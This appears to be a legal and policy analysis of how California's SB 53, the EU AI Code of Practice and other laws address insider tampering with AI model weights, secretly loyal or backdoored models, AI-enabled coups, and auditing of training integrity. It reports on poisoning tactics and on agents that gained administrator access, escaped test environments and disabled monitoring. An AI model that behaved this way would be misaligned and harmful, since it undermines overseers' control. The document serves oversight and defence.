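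Executives hold their powers for the company's purposes. A finance director may be able to authorize payments, but nobody would say she had authorized a secret payment to herself. A chief executive who secretly trains the company's model to serve him personally is in a similar position. Secrecy suggests a lack of authority, because an executive with real authority to make a change has little reason to hide it from the board. If the company's own rules require approval from a security team, an executive's order is also not enough.

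This reply is strong when one executive acts without the board's knowledge, but much weaker when the board agrees or when the executive controls the company and can replace the board. In those cases, SB 53 gives little basis for calling the change unauthorized, however dangerous it is.

The Code avoids part of this problem by listing "senior management" first among its examples of insiders. That example would make no sense if "hostile" simply meant "against management's wishes", so a Signatory's Security Goal has to cover its own leaders. The Code also lists concentration of power among the risks Signatories should consider when identifying systemic risks.

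The Code's listed security measures are less helpful, because the staff who run background checks and inspect training data ultimately report to the executives. Measure 8.1 offers somewhat better protection. A Signatory can satisfy it by having a board committee or independent body oversee risk management, and by appointing a senior risk officer who doesn't also run research or products. These people would have a mandate to ask why a training run had changed, but they would first need to find out about the change.

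### Secret loyalties

The risk of a coup is one reason to plan for a dishonest executive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power. A leader who wants to take over a country normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that replaced them might not refuse.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen: an AI workforce could be openly loyal to the head of an institution, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. Only the secret loyalty looks much like an unauthorized modification. If a chief executive openly orders staff to train a model that obeys him above everyone else, and the board approves, the problem is the change itself, which the company has authorized.

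Davidson and colleagues propose remedies that don't depend on whether an executive had permission to change the model. They want developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. They also want governments to increase their oversight of developers and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one compromised model doesn't end up in all of them.

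In the long term, Banerjee and Aarne are most worried about a model that schemes for its secret master in many situations without waiting for a trigger. They doubt that poisoned web pages could produce such a model, because it may require more precise changes than an outsider can make. An insider could make those changes during post-training, and could first study the developer's data filters to write examples that will pass them.

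This argument warrants caution because no secretly loyal commercial model is publicly known, and Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the intelligence and awareness to scheme on someone's behalf. They forecast that this could change soon.

An executive would also need accomplices to write the examples, run the training and get the model past the company's tests, and any of them could reveal the plan. This is a strong objection today, but it becomes weaker as AI agents take over more of the work, because an executive who could give the whole task to agents would need far fewer accomplices.

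In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that attempting such a coup could make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because the person attempting it has to trust the AI to take power and hand it over, and can't easily use other people to keep the AI under control. This risk ought to deter a prudent executive, but it adds to the danger if an imprudent one goes ahead anyway.

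### What SB 53 still requires

A developer has to comply with its framework even when a change to the weights is authorized. If the framework promises two-person approval with no exception for executives, that requirement applies to the chief executive too. A promise that only "authorized personnel" will make changes probably doesn't limit the chief executive, who can authorize anyone. The framework's ninth topic, internal governance, would be a natural place to explain who can override a control. xAI's governance section refers to internal structures and compliance reviews but doesn't explain this.

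SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements still applies. It covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, and what a large developer says about its compliance. Suppose an executive plants a secret loyalty in a model, and the company then publishes a report stating that its controls worked as described. That statement could be false even if the executive had the power to approve the change. A hidden change is harder to challenge if the company never mentions it and it contradicts nothing the company has published.

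The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith complicates this. The employees who wrote the report may have believed it, so the state would have to argue that the executive's knowledge counts as the company's. The company could answer that the executive was acting against the company. The same argument would make the hidden change unauthorized, so if the state relied on it under the clause on weights, it might weaken its case on false statements. Either way, the penalty falls on the developer, not on the executive.

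### Who can safely report it

The state will probably learn of an executive's hidden change only if someone inside the company reports it. SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects only "covered employees", whose jobs include dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Security staff who guard the weights should qualify. The engineer who maintains the scoring program probably doesn't, unless the job includes safety work, and a contractor who writes training examples may not be an employee. Yet the engineer and the contractor are among the people most likely to notice a strange request.

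SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate, but not reports to a journalist. If the employee shows that the report contributed to retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

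Other employees keep their rights under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects reports of legal violations, so the dispute over who can authorize a change matters a great deal for them. If leadership approved the hidden change and the framework doesn't forbid it, the engineer may have no violation of SB 53 to report, even if the danger is obvious, and would have to identify a breach of some other law. A covered employee, by contrast, could report the danger itself.

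Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally. If an employee finds altered training examples but doesn't know who ordered them, the responsible executive could read the report. Even if the report names the executive, the executive's allies among the officers and directors could still read it.

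The Code describes a much wider group. One of its indicators of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true. That would include the engineer and probably the contractor. But Measure 8.3 offers this only as an example, so a Signatory could point to other signs of a healthy culture. The chapter's recitals leave intact the separate obligations under the EU's whistleblower directive, which apply whether or not a company signs the Code.

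## How compliance is checked, and what later laws ask

As far as the public record shows, neither California nor the European Commission had penalized a developer over the security of its weights by early December 2026. Both had begun to question companies about security, mostly because AI agents had broken out of test environments. The first public dispute under SB 53 was about how to read one passage of a safety framework. It did not involve weights, but a dispute over tampering would probably also depend on how such a passage is read.

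### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under the framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to guard against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

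OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model.

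The Midas Project replied that OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked this ability, especially when an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, didn't find them ambiguous.

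The point about timing is the stronger of the two. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change with a justification, and a remark in a model's safety report is an odd place to do that. OpenAI's best answer is that it changed nothing and only explained what the passage had always meant. If the passage is ambiguous, OpenAI's claim that it had complied would probably be protected, because the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. That excuse doesn't cover breaking the framework itself, but the state would still have to prove what the framework required.

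No public ruling or penalty followed. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

OpenAI wrote the disputed passage in April 2025 for a voluntary policy, but the Midas Project believes it had become a legal duty nine months later. The group could make its accusation only because OpenAI had named both a trigger (high cyber risk) and a consequence (particular safeguards). If the policy had promised "safeguards appropriate to the risk", the group would have had very little to complain about. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said SB 53 asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

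Companies have the same incentive to write vaguely about weights. A company that promises two approvals for every change to its reward program may face disputes about what counts as a change.

In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation. It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Both accusations concern things an outsider can look for. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a report, but not whether a second engineer read a change to the training code. Watchdogs are therefore more likely to catch broken promises about publication than about tampering.

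### California's lawsuit under older laws

By the end of September 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was formally investigating the Hugging Face attack and had served a subpoena on OpenAI. He said in the announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, both during "model testing and development" and when the models are in service. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

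Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains, and the public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models while training and experimenting with them, misled the public about how closely it supervised this work, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

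The last allegation is close to what the state would have to prove under SB 53. According to press reports, the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, which may explain why Bonta led with other laws. Those older laws also let the state challenge the conduct directly, without first identifying a promise in a framework.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the older law, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. However, a court could count a great many violations of the older law if it treated each misleading statement or each intrusion separately. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

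OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

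According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. On a system that holds checkpoints or training code, that access would let an agent edit a checkpoint or the code that trains the next model. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Nothing public indicates that any agent altered weights, but an agent that can both gain such access and disable monitoring could alter them and leave a poor record of the change.

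The Unfair Competition Law might also cover promises that SB 53 does not. Security practices in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework are probably not part of its California framework. But if OpenAI told the public that it required several people to approve changes when it did not, the state could argue that the statement was misleading wherever it appeared. That argument would be much weaker against Anthropic's roadmap, because Anthropic warns readers that its goals are not hard commitments.

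Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies on 12 November under California's Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Unfair Competition Law is the natural route for private groups. They generally have to show that they lost money or property, which would be difficult for someone worried about a backdoor that nobody has found.

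California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, has no publicly known guidance on the weights clause. This is little evidence of what companies have reported, because the act exempts their reports from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined reports. The summary might show that someone had altered a model's weights and caused an injury, but it probably wouldn't explain how.

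### What the Commission can do since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Before then it relied heavily on companies' goodwill. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission was discussing OpenAI's offer of access to a cybersecurity model, but had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without agreeing on access.

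According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can now require documents and information under Article 91 and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can then order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* notes that the higher figure applies. The percentage therefore applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

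An evaluation would not necessarily expose tampering. If Commission staff could only send requests to the coding model, they would face the same problem as any other tester who doesn't know the trigger. Article 92 also allows the Commission to ask for source code, which could reveal more if it includes the training and scoring programs. However, a company could argue that evaluating a model requires only the code that runs it.

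The power to interview people and inspect premises would be the most useful for investigating a suspicious training run. Mondaq describes this power in connection with AI systems, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model, rather than models themselves. It is unclear whether an inspection of the chatbot could extend to the machines that trained its model.

The Commission also has limited staff. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is enough to read frameworks and question companies, but not to follow every frontier developer's training runs.

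### The August requests and their follow-up

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and security, and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed to TVN24 that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

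The Commission has not published the questions. The fullest account comes from Virkkunen's interview in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She said the Commission wanted to know whether companies had good cybersecurity and physical protection to prevent "humans or AI" from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

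Virkkunen's phrase "humans or AI" could include employees and a company's own AI agents, so the requests probably touched on insiders. She does not mention anyone altering a model. Mondaq describes the requests more broadly, as about protecting models from "physical, human and AI-related risks". That could include tampering, but it is a law firm's paraphrase. On the available evidence, the Commission's first questions emphasized theft, as Commitment 6 of the Code does.

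The questions about training data concern the summary of training content that the Act requires to help copyright holders and others, so they don't fill the gap. Such a summary might show that a company trained on a certain collection of code, but not that an employee later added a few hundred poisoned files to it.

Companies could still have described integrity controls in their answers. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity and does not limit this to preventing theft. A company that gives an incorrect or misleading answer risks a fine, so it must be able to defend its answers, just as it must defend the statements in a Californian framework, although the public does not see the answers.

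Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) stressed in October, when the Commission was reviewing the replies, that a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law. It also reports Virkkunen's view that the Act's rules cover a model's whole lifecycle. That view supports applying the security duty during training, although a commissioner's remark to the press doesn't bind a court.

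In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could reveal changes to training security, but the questions were prompted by agents' attacks on other organizations. No fine or public finding of a breach had followed by early December.

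Other people can report problems to the AI Office. The engineer who noticed altered training examples could use the whistleblower tool the office has launched. Companies that build their own products on a model can also complain that its provider has infringed the Act. A software firm that built a programming assistant on the backdoored coding model could do so if it traced the security holes back to the model.

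### Signatories and companies that did not sign

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all signed the Code's safety chapter, but Meta publicly declined to sign the Code in July 2025.

The Act applies equally to companies that did not sign the Code. They must show that they comply by other adequate means, and the Commission's guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with the Code's and explain the differences. Mätzler likewise interprets the August requests to mean that providers should either have signed the Code or be complying with its three chapters in another way. Companies that did not sign can therefore expect more questions, and they have no agreed list of measures to cite.

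A company that hasn't signed the Code could, on paper, have a wider duty on tampering than a signatory, because it has to comply with Article 55 directly and can't rely on the narrow reading of Commitment 6. In practice, the Commission would find it hard to demand much more from non-signatories than from signatories.

The Commission has not publicly settled how to read Commitment 6. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 and gives companies a checklist for dividing up responsibility. One of the four responsibilities is "risk assurance", which means checking whether the company's risk management works. A good assurance team could examine training records and report to the board, but only if the company gives it access to the records. A similar checklist for Commitment 6 would be more useful for addressing tampering.

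### New York, Illinois and California's later measures

New York's RAISE Act was originally worded differently from SB 53. The version the Legislature passed in June 2025 required protections against unauthorized access to frontier models and against their misuse. It also made it a reportable incident if the controls on who can modify a model failed critically and the failure was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been injured. The case of the coding model discovered before launch might have qualified, since the model's altered examples were evidence that such controls had failed.

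Later amendments brought New York's act much closer to SB 53. They appear to keep the substance of California's clause on unauthorized modification of unreleased weights, so New York would be a second state with the same phrase and the same uncertainty about training. The amended act requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, but the shorter deadline doesn't help if the definition of an incident leaves out tampering that has harmed no one.

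Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, an idea that California dropped from SB 53 before passing it. The value of such an audit for training integrity depends on the standard auditors apply. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, and the framework covers only access to weight files, they could give the company a clean report without examining the training code.

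In the versions that California lawmakers debated in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 would have created a register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. Neither proposal broadens the clause on weights. Rules on auditors' conduct would still matter, because a developer that can choose and dismiss its auditor may prefer one who doesn't ask how its reward program works.

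Governor Newsom has also ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Such a switch is useful once someone knows that a model is dangerous, but a backdoor makes the danger hard to detect.

### Federal preemption

Congress could remove SB 53's duties by passing a law that preempts them. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws or put pressure on states, but it can't repeal a state law. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI.

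No federal statute or court ruling is publicly known to have displaced SB 53 by early December 2026. Uuk, summarizing the Financial Times, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. A federal law that only stopped states from acting now looks less likely, but Congress could still replace state laws with a national standard. That standard could strengthen or weaken protection against tampering, depending on its wording. For example, a federal duty to prevent theft of weights that also preempted SB 53 would leave weights less protected against tampering than they are now.

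### What an auditor would need to see

A framework describes the rules a company intends to follow. Determining whether anyone tampered with a model requires records of the particular training run, which the company doesn't publish. For example, if a company promises in its framework that two people will approve every change to training code, a reader still can't tell from the framework whether two people approved a particular change, or whether the machines then ran the approved version.

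An auditor would first need the approvals and signed records of origin to tell the toy model's three identical files apart. The approvals have to predate the run, because otherwise someone could write them to match whatever happened.

Records can be false, so the auditor also needs a way to test them, such as rerunning parts of the training. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the auditor reruns 50, chosen at random. If someone directly edited a single checkpoint and falsified the record to match, the auditor has a 5 percent chance of choosing the affected stretch. If the changes affect 100 stretches, the chance of choosing at least one is over 99 percent. Because a single edit would probably go undetected, this test can't replace a log that the attacker is unable to rewrite.

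Rerunning also misses corrupted inputs. If an engineer added a bad scoring rule before the run, the auditor's rerun will use it too and produce the same weights. To catch this, the auditor has to read the scoring program, or at least every change since the last audit, and ask why each change was approved. That takes people who understand both machine learning and security.

With the board's permission, an auditor could test the controls directly by asking an engineer to try to slip a harmless marked example into the training data, or to run an unapproved version of the code. If the attempt succeeds, the written procedure isn't working. The auditor should also ask who can override the controls and see a list of every override.

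Some of this evidence can't be public because it would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, but outside auditors should still be able to check it confidentially. The open letter summarized by Uuk objects that the most demanding European duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Its examples are computing power and evaluation results, which are easier to check than the history of a training run.

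Getting access may be harder than knowing what to ask for. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If Bonta is right, even subpoenas did not produce a full list of incidents, and an auditor of training integrity would need far more than a list. The AI Office is exploring a closer arrangement and, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, seeks expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Evaluators working inside a company could see training records as the company creates them, if their task covers how the model was made as well as how it behaves.
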